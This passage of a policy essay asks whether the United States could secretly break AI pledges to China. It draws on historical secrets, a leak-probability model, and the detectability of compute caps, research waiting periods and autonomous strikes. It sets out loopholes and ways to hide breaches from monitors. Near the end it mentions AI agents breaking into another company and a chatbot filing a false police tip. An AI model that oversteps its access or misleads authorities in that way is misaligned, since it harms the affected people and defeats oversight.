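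Two prominent employees then resigned and criticized their companies. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon left in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Some critics speak out without leaving. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk.

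These statements are judgments about risk, responsibility and culture. A rival checking a pledge would need facts, such as when employees began using a model, how much computing went into it or what instructions a military customer gave. Robinson's job must have involved confidential information about OpenAI's models, but an opinion about the company's culture discloses none of the secrets that the contract covers.

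Contracts are only one reason for this restraint. Researchers who fear that AI is advancing too fast may also fear that publishing technical details would help other developers catch up. Even the people who signed the 2024 letter accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets. Most AI employees know nothing about classified uses of their company's models, so outsiders can infer little from their silence on the subject. People who do know sometimes talk to reporters, usually anonymously, as they did about Google's classified contract and Maven's role in the bombing of Iran.

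The public statements of 2026 are weak evidence of how staff would react to a broken pledge. None of the existing promises to China limits the companies' training or internal use of models, so those 1,100 employees had no such breach to report. If Washington accepted a limit of the kind they want, many of them would have a strong reason to expose a company that ignored it, but they might not be able to see the breach. On October 8 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading developers. If many follow this advice, the companies will have fewer employees who would object to a secret violation, although those who leave could speak more freely about what they had seen.

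### A public duty or help for a rival?

A potential whistleblower would have to decide whether exposing an American breach served the public or helped China, and the answer would depend heavily on the breach. An officer who learned that software was launching strikes without human approval might be horrified with or without a promise to China, though the promise would make it easier to explain why the president was wrong. An engineer who learned that a company had started using a model on day 45 of a 60-day waiting period might see only a technicality, particularly if managers said that Chinese companies were cheating too.

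A whistleblower's public case would also depend on how the president had presented the pledge at home. If the president had repeatedly told voters that humans controlled every major strike, a whistleblower could say that Americans deserved the truth. That argument would be much weaker if the pledge were a quiet understanding that few Americans had heard of, and the administration could more easily call the disclosure a gift to Beijing.

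The people with clearances who could prove a breach are probably less likely than the rest of the industry to sympathize with a Chinese complaint. The government screens clearance applicants for divided loyalty and foreign ties, and people who object strongly to military AI may never apply. But many cleared people take seriously an oath to the Constitution and the idea that officials must not deceive Congress.

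Foreign-born engineers would face additional dangers. Gitau and colleagues point out that many AI workers hold visas that depend on their employer, so losing a job could mean leaving the country. A Chinese citizen who exposed an American violation would also have to expect to be accused of spying, however good the evidence was. Foreigners can rarely get security clearances, so they are more likely to know about a breach inside a company than one inside the Pentagon.

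An insider could report a breach to Congress or an inspector general without giving information to a foreign government. This is the safest course legally and probably the easiest to reconcile with loyalty to the country. It might persuade officials to end the breach, but China might not learn that the United States had broken its promise.

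## How long do American secrets last, and have they included broken commitments?

Many American secrets have become public through leaks, congressional investigations or the government's own announcements. The table shows how long this took in five well-documented cases, measured from the start of the secret activity to the first detailed public account of it.

| Secret | Start | Public exposure | Delay | Rule at issue |
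|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | August 1942 | August 1945 | 3 years | None |
| Shellfish toxin kept by the CIA | February 1970 | September 1975 | 5 years 7 months | Presidential order and, from March 1975, possibly the Biological Weapons Convention |
| Secret biodefense projects | 1997 | September 2001 | About 4 years | Biological Weapons Convention |
| Warrantless surveillance | October 2001 | December 2005 | 4 years 2 months | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act |
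| CIA prisons | March 2002 | November 2005 | 3 years 7 months | Convention against Torture |

### The Manhattan Project

The Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942 to build an atomic bomb. About 125,000 people worked on it at its peak, but nearly all knew only their own task. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, operators adjusted the dials on machines that separated uranium, and most learned what they had been making only when the public did. Officials briefed only a few leaders of Congress, which funded the project largely on trust. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Most newspapers complied when the wartime Office of Censorship asked them not to mention atomic research. The government itself chose when to reveal the secret. On August 6, 1945, Truman announced that an atomic bomb had destroyed much of Hiroshima.

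The Soviet Union had known for most of that time. A British source gave it papers on bomb research in 1941. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that this pointed to a secret program. By 1945 two scientists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, had separately given Moscow details of the plutonium bomb. When Truman told Stalin that July about a new weapon of unusual force, Stalin already knew what he meant.

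The Manhattan Project broke no promise to the Soviet Union, and the government could defend its secrecy by pointing to the war and the fear that Germany would build a bomb first. The case shows that a rival with good spies can discover a program that Congress and the newspapers miss. But Moscow was lucky to find sympathetic scientists inside the project. A government that learns of a breach from spies may also have to keep quiet about it to protect them.

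### The CIA's shellfish toxin

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered American stocks destroyed. On February 14, 1970, he extended the policy to toxins, which are poisons made by living things. The CIA had 5 grams of shellfish toxin at Fort Detrick, an Army laboratory in Maryland. CIA employees moved it to a storeroom in Washington, along with about 6 grams more that had apparently belonged to the Army. *Church Committee Created*, a Senate history page, describes the stock as enough to kill thousands.

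Very few people knew. William Colby, then the CIA's director, said in *Statement by W. E. Colby Director of Central Intelligence* (1975) that only two or three CIA officers at a time had clearance for the work at Fort Detrick. Two mid-level officers agreed that nobody had told their superiors, even their immediate boss, about keeping the toxin.

The secret came out through an internal review. In 1973 the CIA had tried to identify all its questionable activities but missed the toxin. In April 1975 an officer who was not directly involved in the Fort Detrick project described it in response to Colby's repeated requests for information. A search found the toxin on May 20. The CIA told the White House and, in June, Frank Church's Senate committee, which was investigating the intelligence agencies. Church held public hearings on the toxin in September.

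The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), the record of those hearings, shows how poorly the president's order was communicated. Richard Helms, the CIA's director in 1970, said he had passed it on orally and thought the Army had destroyed everything. Nathan Gordon, who had run the CIA's chemistry branch, testified that nobody had ever told him of such an order. Senator Walter Mondale pointed out that an inventory prepared around the time of the move left out the toxin, an omission he thought came close to fraud.

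The CIA said the branch chief saw no sense in destroying the toxin because it had been so costly and difficult to extract. Helms added that it might have medical uses and called the affair an aberration. The same storeroom held other toxic substances, which officials considered exempt from Nixon's order because they were not meant as general weapons of war, according to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*.

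Opening the hearings, Church said that the CIA had kept the poisons for five years after the United States made "a solemn international commitment" to give them up. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, corrected the chronology. Nixon's renunciation was unilateral, and the treaty had become binding on the United States only in March 1975, about eight weeks before the search. The treaty also gave members nine months to destroy their stocks. The CIA had therefore disobeyed a president for five years but may not have broken the treaty. The Soviet Union was secretly violating it on an enormous scale.

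Leonard did not expect the discovery to discourage other countries from arms control, because senior American officials had not deliberately evaded the treaty. But he thought other governments would now ask for more than an assurance that the United States would comply. American negotiators had often argued that a treaty needed no complicated enforcement provisions because nobody could doubt American compliance, and that had usually been enough.

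The affair also shows that a president can make a promise sincerely and not know that subordinates are breaking it. Nixon had publicized his decision around the world. A foreign intelligence service that read his private papers would have found evidence of good faith, but the evidence of the violation was in a storeroom of about 8 by 10 feet.

### The biodefense projects

On September 4, 2001, The New York Times revealed several secret American projects on germ weapons. In one, begun in 1997, the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs, but did not fill it with a dangerous agent. In another, the Pentagon assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same, and used it to make harmless bacteria. The Defense Intelligence Agency also planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists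 had engineered and that might defeat existing vaccines. The government has not published how many people knew about the projects.

The Biological Weapons Convention permits members to hold germs and toxins in types and quantities that they can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes. A separate clause bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes, and states no exception for defensive research. Critics argued that a working copy of a bomblet was a means of delivery, whatever the CIA meant to learn from it. They added that Washington would have called the same work a violation if Iran had done it. The government replied that whether work is legal under the treaty depends on its purpose, and that the government could not protect people from a weapon without knowing how it worked. Officials had disagreed about this among themselves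 before the projects became public.

Members of the treaty are supposed to exchange yearly declarations about their biodefense work, but the United States had not declared these projects. In July 2001, six weeks before the article, it had also rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the treaty, saying inspections would endanger national security and commercial secrets. No international body ever ruled on the projects. The attacks of September 11 came a week after the article, and anthrax letters soon followed, which made defensive research much easier to justify. Other governments knew the facts after publication, but still had to argue about what the United States had intended.

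### Warrantless surveillance

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required the government to get a court order before conducting electronic surveillance inside the United States for foreign intelligence. On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some international communications without such an order. The NSA needed a reasonable basis to conclude that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. Bush renewed the program about every 45 days.

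By June 2002 over 500 people had been cleared for the program, according to a leaked NSA report quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, but few of them were official overseers. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of five agencies, says that until January 2006 the presiding judge was the only member of the surveillance court who knew of it. The NSA's own inspector general did not get access until August 2002. David Addington, an aide to Vice President Dick Cheney, could personally decide who in the administration was let in, WBUR (2009) reported.

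Until 2003 John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who knew of the program, and he wrote the opinions supporting it. He argued that the 1978 law did not restrict the president's wartime powers. His successors found serious factual and legal flaws in that reasoning, and several senior officials at the Justice Department and the FBI considered resigning in March 2004. Bush agreed to change the program. The public did not learn of this dispute until 2007, when James Comey, the former deputy attorney general, described it to the Senate.

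Members of Congress and their staff received 17 briefings before the program became public. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director for most of that time, told the inspectors general that nobody at the briefings had ever suggested stopping it. But Senator Jay Rockefeller sent Cheney a handwritten letter of concern in July 2003, complaining that secrecy prevented him from consulting his staff or outside lawyers. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope and released it only after newspapers had reported on the program.

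New York Times reporters had learned of the program before the November 2004 presidential election. The administration told the paper's editors that publication would help terrorists, and they held the story for more than a year. They published it on December 16, 2005, when one of the reporters, James Risen, was about to reveal the program in a book. Bush confirmed the program's existence the next day. The administration defended it as an exercise of the president's constitutional powers and argued that Congress had approved such measures when it authorized force against those responsible for September 11.

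Even then, the public knew about only part of the program. A draft report by the NSA Office of the Inspector General shows that the agency had also received permission to collect metadata, such as records of who had called whom. USA Today described the collection of telephone records in 2006, but the government did not acknowledge it until after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of secret documents in 2013, almost 12 years after the collection began.

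The surveillance broke no promise to a foreign government, since the law protected people in the United States. It is still a hard case for anyone who relies on American openness, because the program stayed secret through a presidential election even though cleared lawyers objected, a senior senator was worried and a leading newspaper had the facts.

### The CIA's prisons

The CIA opened its first secret prison for terrorism suspects in Thailand in March 2002, and later ran others in Eastern Europe and elsewhere. In December 2002, The Washington Post reported that the CIA was holding suspects abroad and interrogating them roughly. The Post published a detailed account of the secret prisons on November 2, 2005, but at the request of American officials it did not name the Eastern European countries involved. President George W. Bush acknowledged the program on September 6, 2006. A summary of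 a Senate investigation, published in December 2014, counted 119 detainees and found that the CIA had used its harsh interrogation methods on at least 39 of them.

The number of people who knew about the program is not public. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned of it on the day Bush announced it, because the CIA had briefed only the committee's leaders and a few staff. Some foreign officials knew because their governments provided the sites.

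The CIA's interrogation program comes closest of the five cases to a broken treaty. The United States ratified the Convention against Torture in 1994. The treaty bans deliberately inflicting severe pain or suffering to obtain information, even in exceptional circumstances. In August 2002 the Justice Department advised that, under the American law that implements the treaty, physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. On that reading, the CIA could keep a prisoner awake for days or simulate drowning without committing torture. Lawyers also argued that the treaty's weaker ban on cruel and degrading treatment did not protect foreigners whom the United States held abroad.

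The committee of experts that monitors the treaty rejected much of this. In May 2006 it told the United States that secret detention was in itself a violation, and regretted that American representatives would not comment on whether the prisons existed. The treaty requires its members to report on their own compliance, but that did not help the committee while the United States was keeping the facts secret. President Barack Obama said in August 2014 that "we tortured some folks", more than 12 years after the first prison opened and almost nine years after the public learned of the prisons.

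The European Court of Human Rights later found that three other members of the convention, Poland, Romania and Lithuania, had hosted CIA prisons, so not all of the other members were deceived. When a treaty has many members, some may have reason to help conceal another member's breach. This is less likely when a promise binds only two rivals.

### A formula for keeping secrets

People often doubt that a large secret can last, because someone would have talked. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to turn this intuition into a probability. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would have required far too many people to stay silent.

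His model assumes that N people know a secret and that each has the same small chance, p, of revealing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. It treats their leaks as independent, and assumes that one leak is enough to expose the secret. The chance that one person keeps quiet for a year is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one talks is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses this as the average rate of exposure per year. If the number of people stays constant, the standard formula for rare, random events gives the chance of exposure by year t:

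L(t) = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets.

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals, assuming that each secret had reached at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out:

| Scandal | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated p, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's collection of internet data, revealed by Snowden | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
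| Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

For his main results he used the PRISM estimate, the lowest of the three, to be generous to believers in conspiracies.

Suppose p, the chance that any one person who knows a secret reveals it in a given year, is 4 in a million. If 500 people know the secret, the chance that at least one of them reveals it in a given year is about 0.002, and the chance over five years is 1 − exp(−0.01), or about 1%. If 30,000 people know, the yearly chance rises to about 0.113 and the five-year chance to 1 − exp(−0.565), or about 43%.

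Grimes published a *Correction* (2016) five weeks after the paper. The original formula was wrong for groups whose size changes, such as the aging participants in a single past event. In the original graphs, the chance that such a secret had already come out could fall as participants died, which is impossible because a secret that has come out stays out. The corrected version adds up the risk year by year. The formula for a group of constant size and the estimates of p did not change. Grimes used the corrected version again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

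The paper, which journalists reported as evidence that big conspiracies unravel, also implies that fairly small ones can last. Grimes calculates that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure, and that 502 people could do so for 25 years. He concludes that when secrets last, it is probably more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet. This is discouraging for a treaty partner, since some AI projects might need only a few hundred people to know what they were really working on.

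### Can the formula be trusted?

The results depend heavily on p, and Grimes's highest estimate is about 60 times his lowest. The next table gives the chance of exposure within five years for each.

| People who know | If p is 4 in a million | If p is 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 44% |
| 2,500 | 5% | 90% |
| 30,000 | 43% | 99% |

A secret shared by 500 people would reach an even chance of exposure after about 350 years with the lower figure and about six years with the higher one. Beijing cannot use an estimate this uncertain to judge whether to expect a leak.

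The 43% figure for 30,000 people is also less informative than it seems, because it mostly restates an assumption. Grimes obtained the lower p by assuming that a secret known to 30,000 people had an even chance of coming out within six years, so the formula gives slightly less than an even chance after five.

The figure of 30,000 is doubtful because it is roughly the NSA's whole staff. Grimes acknowledges that far fewer people probably knew of PRISM, and says he chose a high number to keep p low. If only 1,000 people knew, the same calculation would make p about 30 times higher, and the five-year risk for a 500-person secret would rise from 1% to about 26%. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that an institution's size does not even roughly indicate how many people know a secret inside it. For example, the formula gives the Manhattan Project, with 125,000 people and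 the lower p, a 69% chance of exposure in three years, but most of those people had no secret to reveal beyond their own job.

Hagen, an independent scholar, also argues that the three scandals are too different to yield a common rate. The Tuskegee researchers had published their work in medical journals, so outsiders could confirm the story once they took an interest. Snowden had to copy secret files and flee the country.

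One leak is often not enough to expose a secret. Hagen points out that in 2006 Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician, said the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and that two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm. Their warnings received some coverage but did not settle the matter, whereas Snowden had documents. In the Tuskegee case, a group of Black professionals sent an editorial about the study to two leading newspapers, and nothing came of it. For a treaty partner, the relevant date is when the evidence becomes hard to deny, which may be years after the first person talks.

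Hagen wants more broadly to show that nobody should dismiss conspiracy theories as a class, and some of the examples, such as confessions to the Kennedy assassination, are weak. The objections to Grimes's method do not depend on those examples.

As Grimes makes clear, the model also leaves out discovery by outsiders. Satellites, auditors, court cases and hostile spies can all reveal a secret even if every insider keeps it. For the shellfish toxin, with three people and the lower p, the model gives about a 6 in 100,000 chance of exposure over five years. The toxin came to light because the CIA searched its own storerooms.

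People do not leak independently of one another, although the formula assumes they do. The Post's article on the prisons and the Times's article on surveillance appeared about six weeks apart, after four years in which the shock of September 11 had made many officials and editors more willing to keep secrets. The shellfish toxin came to light in 1975, when Congress was already investigating the CIA and its director was urging staff to come forward. A change in political mood affects thousands of people at once. If they tend to talk or stay silent at the same times, a secret is more likely to survive the silent years than the formula implies, even if the average person is as likely to leak as the formula assumes.

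### Counting only the secrets that came out

The most serious problem with both the formula and the five historical cases is that researchers can study only the secrets they know about. Grimes concedes that using exposed conspiracies may have made his estimates of p too high. He thinks his other cautious choices more than compensate, and he points to small conspiracies that collapsed quickly, such as Watergate. But Watergate was also exposed, so it is subject to the same bias.

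Studying only the secrets that have come out could greatly understate how long secrets last. If 1,000 secret programs were each known to 500 people, and Grimes's lower p were correct, about 10 would come out within five years. A historian who studied those 10 would find that they had lasted two and a half years on average, and might conclude that American secrets are short-lived. The other 990 would still be secret and, if the formula held indefinitely, would last another 500 years on average.

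Nobody knows whether the real world resembles this example, but some secrets have lasted far longer than the five in the table. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. They rigged many of the machines so they could read the messages. Reporters published strong suspicions in the 1990s, but the detailed internal history did not become public until February 2020, 50 years after the purchase.

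Official investigations only partly correct the bias. The Church Committee interviewed about 800 people and had unusual political support, but the CIA designed its access rules to keep investigators away from its most important records, according to Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi, writing for the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents. In the surveillance case, five former officials, including Addington and Yoo, did not give interviews to the inspectors general.

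The five cases show that Americans have kept important activities from the public for years, and that at least one of those activities broke a treaty, according to the experts who monitor that treaty. The cases cannot be used to estimate what share of American secrets come out or how long a typical one lasts.

### What delay means for a treaty partner

Late disclosure matters more to a treaty partner, who needs to know in time to respond, than to historians or voters, who can still judge a government after the event. Hagen argues that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose. By the time the Post described the CIA's prisons in 2005, nearly all of the 119 detainees had already entered them. The government announced the Manhattan Project only after it had used the bomb.

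The median delay in the table is about four years. If a breach had begun when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and had taken four years to surface, it would have come to light only at the end of November 2026. The other side would have spent most of the chatbot era keeping a promise that its rival had abandoned. Even nine months, the time the Post took to publish its first partial report on the CIA's detainees, is several times longer than a 60-day waiting period.

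Some recent disclosures have been much faster, but the five older cases are a better guide to what happens when the people in charge want to keep something hidden. The terms of Google's classified contract leaked within days, but it was a business deal that company staff could discuss without describing a secret operation. AI companies have revealed some internal models within weeks, though they chose what to reveal.

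Exposure also did not end the activities at once. Bush kept the surveillance program going for more than a year after the Times article, until a court agreed to supervise parts of it. The CIA held prisoners in secret for another ten months after the Post's account, and briefly did so again in 2007. A foreign government estimating how long such conduct could last would have to count both the time before the secret came out and the time Washington spent denying, defending and then changing its conduct.

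The prospect of eventual exposure can still deter officials who care about their reputations or fear prosecution, but in these cases officials faced mild legal consequences. The Justice Department closed its last criminal investigation into the CIA's treatment of detainees in 2012 without charging anyone. In 2013 a judge sentenced John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who had publicly confirmed that the agency used waterboarding, to 30 months in prison for revealing a covert officer's name to a reporter. An official weighing a breach of an AI pledge could reasonably conclude from this history that the breach might come to light only after the president had left office, and that the person who revealed it might be in more legal danger than those who had approved it.

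## Which AI pledges could the United States break without being caught?

China could look for a breach itself rather than wait for an American insider or newspaper to expose one. It has satellites, hackers and spies, and its analysts can read American building permits, financial filings and research papers. How much China could find depends on what the pledge restricts. It would be more likely to detect a data center built for a record training run, which can cover many acres, than permission for a program to launch a strike, which might be a single software setting.

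### What China could learn without American help

Satellites are good at finding large buildings that give off a lot of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimated the smallest data center that various methods could detect. They measured size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and uses cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

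The 10,000 figure rests on limited evidence. In a test, a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Estimates for sites that an owner tries to hide depend more on judgment. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest would be difficult to conceal. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a state might build underground, put the site inside a power plant or pump the heat into a large body of water. Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, and point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much. A military site might therefore not need the public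 grid.

Investigators can also find computing power by tracing chip sales. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more confident and estimates that investigators could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. That would still leave about 300,000 chips missing. The estimate is a judgment, and it assumes access to customer records from Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, which China could not demand without American help.

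Trade, banking and electricity records contain clues too. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a foreign service could look for unusual chip purchases, or steal power-grid data and estimate a site's computing from its energy use. They caution that such estimates might reveal only large violations. These methods also work best against a country with few data centers, where a sudden shipment of chips would stand out more than it would in the United States. China could at least use satellite images to check what American companies say about their construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as an independent check on both company statements and permits.

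Hiring and published research reveal less. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people do work that matters to frontier AI, so a spy agency could try to follow the most important ones. China would probably notice if 50 well-known researchers left their companies for unexplained government jobs, but it would be much less likely to notice one company moving 50 of its own staff to a new project. Like Flyorov in 1942, Chinese analysts could also watch for researchers who suddenly stop publishing, but the leading AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret.

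Espionage could fill many of these gaps. Training logs, staff messages and strike records are all on computers, and a foreign intelligence service might hack them or recruit their administrators. American experts worry a good deal about Chinese spying on AI companies, mainly because they fear theft. RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, ranks developers' research insights among the most valuable assets in AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, warned that a national AI project built from existing parts could have Chinese "trojan horses" deep in its data centers. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, published by AI Frontiers, reports that a RAND study's lead author thought such a project would need the highest of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to withstand spy organizations with 1,000 or more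 staff.

A spy who can copy a training method can probably also see when the training ended. Chinese intelligence may therefore know about American conduct that no newspaper has reported. If so, estimates based on public disclosures would overstate how long a breach stayed hidden from Beijing. But fear of Chinese spying is not evidence of what China has obtained, and stolen records can mislead. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but also produce so much disinformation and noise that agencies will depend more on human sources.

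### A human in every major operation

In Bessent's narrowest version of the Shenzhen understanding, neither the United States nor China would launch a major military operation without a human involved. The clearest breach would be a program that started a large attack because it calculated that some condition had been met, without an officer's approval. In a less obvious case, an officer would have a screen and a button for approving the attack but only a few seconds to use them.

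Engineers, officers and lawyers have to build, test and authorize the software, so perhaps dozens or hundreds of them would know that it could launch an attack. Far fewer people, perhaps only the crew on duty and whoever read the logs, would know that it had launched one on a particular night.

Radar could not show whether a human had decided to launch, but timing might offer a clue. If American forces struck within seconds of an event that nobody could have predicted, no human had weighed that decision at the time. But a commander could have approved the response in advance, and American officials would call this the human involvement they had promised. Chinese intelligence might also intercept messages between headquarters and notice that some of those usually sent before an attack were missing. That would require good knowledge of American routines, and the messages could also be missing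 because of a change of equipment.

The public would probably learn of a breach soonest if the software made a terrible mistake, because investigators would ask who had approved the strike, and reporters and families would press for an answer. If the attack succeeded, few people would have a reason to examine the logs, and the breach might stay secret for years or forever.

### A cap on training compute

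Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and require monitoring above 10^22 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten compare other proposals, in which the ban starts as high as 10^27 FLOP.

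A breach would consist of training a model past the limit. The time needed, in seconds, is

C / (N × s × u)

where C is the cap in FLOP, N is the number of chips, s is each chip's top speed and u is the share of that speed that training achieves. An H100's top speed is about 10^15 FLOP a second. The table assumes that training achieves 40% of it.

| H100-equivalents | Power needed | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP | Would satellites find the site if nobody hid it? |
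|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | 29 days | 79 years | Probably not |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | 3 days | 8 years | Probably |
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | 7 hours | 9.5 months | Yes |

A strict cap is therefore easier to break in secret than a loose one. A developer could pass 10^24 FLOP in a month at a site with cooling like a hospital's. It would need about 80,000 chips, and enough power to run them, to pass 10^27 within a year. Better methods also reduce the computing that a dangerous model requires. RAND reports that the amount needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer two years from now could match today's results with an eighth of the chips.

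War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, calls limits on training compute "moderately transparent" because data centers and their power sources are visible. This is the best argument that a large breach would be noticed, and it is a good one against a country that tried to build a secret site. But an American developer would have little reason to build one, because it could exceed the cap in a data center that China had watched since construction began.

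*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that measurements such as power draw may help distinguish AI development from ordinary use. An outside observer would at best know a site's total power draw. That total limits how much computing could be happening there, which could clear a small site of suspicion. At a large site, the same total could come from one prohibited training run, ten permitted ones, or answering customers' questions.

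People inside the company would have better evidence. Hundreds of employees at a large developer might know that a big run was under way, though perhaps only dozens would know how much computing it had used. A run that took up most of the company's chips for months could slow its service to customers, which competitors would notice. China could test the model once it was on sale, but might not be able to tell whether its abilities came from extra computing or better methods. The public would probably need months or longer to find out. It took about ten months to learn that progress in OpenAI's pretraining had sped up, even though OpenAI was not hiding a violation.

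A Chinese government monitoring such a cap would have to decide how much doubt it would accept. In 1963, American and Soviet negotiators trying to ban nuclear tests faced a similar problem, because their instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. They disagreed over how many inspections a ban would need. War on the Rocks points out that each side's number was a political judgment about acceptable uncertainty rather than a technical finding. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

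A developer could also defeat the cap's purpose without breaking its wording by stopping just short of the limit, declaring the model finished and then starting a separate run to improve it. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by separately limiting later training to 10^23 FLOP. Lawyers would still have to decide whether the cap covered the computing that an older model used to generate training data for a new one.

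### A waiting period before AI research

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. On November 30 he proposed barring companies, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models (quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A government agency could extend the period.

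Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before its researchers use that model to make later ones more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes this promise and considers it hopelessly inadequate. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic's promise is voluntary, but governments could adopt the same wait in a pledge covering every American and Chinese developer.

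Both versions allow a company's employees to test the model and use it for safety research from the first day. Someone would break the pledge by giving the model a forbidden task, such as making the company's training code faster. The same chips would run the same model either way, so a satellite or a power meter could not detect the difference.

The experiments that came out of such a breach might be just as hard to find. Scher cites a study which found that developers had used fewer than eight H100s for around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. Developers need more computing to confirm that an idea works at full scale, but they could do that after the period ended.

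How many people would know depends on how the company cheated. If managers gave the model to every researcher, hundreds or thousands of employees would know within days. If they gave it to one trusted team that directed thousands of AI agents, a few dozen people might know. Outside evaluators with access to company records could also notice. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps for the whole industry. Without a leak or a hacked log, outsiders would probably learn the dates only after the wait ended, if at all.

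In Lifland's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, delays AI that can fully automate AI research by a median of about two months. A 14-day wait delays it by about two weeks. The model is built on the forecasters' judgments, and Lifland stresses that these estimates are highly uncertain. If they are roughly right, a country that ignored the longer wait while its rival obeyed could reach that milestone about two months earlier.

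A company's lawyers could find several loopholes in the wording. Anthropic's promise starts when training ends, so a company with the same rule could use an unfinished version of the model before then. It could also have the new model teach a smaller one, then use the smaller one instead. Or it could describe a project as safety research even if the results made the next model more capable. Amodei points out that using AI to improve AI covers a wide range of activities, and that companies have used AI for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips.

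### A duty to report incidents

Suppose each government had to tell the other about every serious AI incident within 72 hours. The United States could break this pledge by saying nothing. Dozens or hundreds of people might know about an incident, including engineers, managers, lawyers and victims, but only a few officials might know that the government had decided not to report it.

Some incidents leave evidence that outsiders can find. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was another company with its own records. A Chinese company hit by a similar attack could tell its government the same day. Even then, investigators would have to recognize that AI was responsible, which the Philadelphia police failed to do with the false tip from Claude. An incident on a classified network might leave no such evidence. If a targeting program misidentified a hospital during an exercise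 and an officer caught the error, the only evidence would be in secret files.

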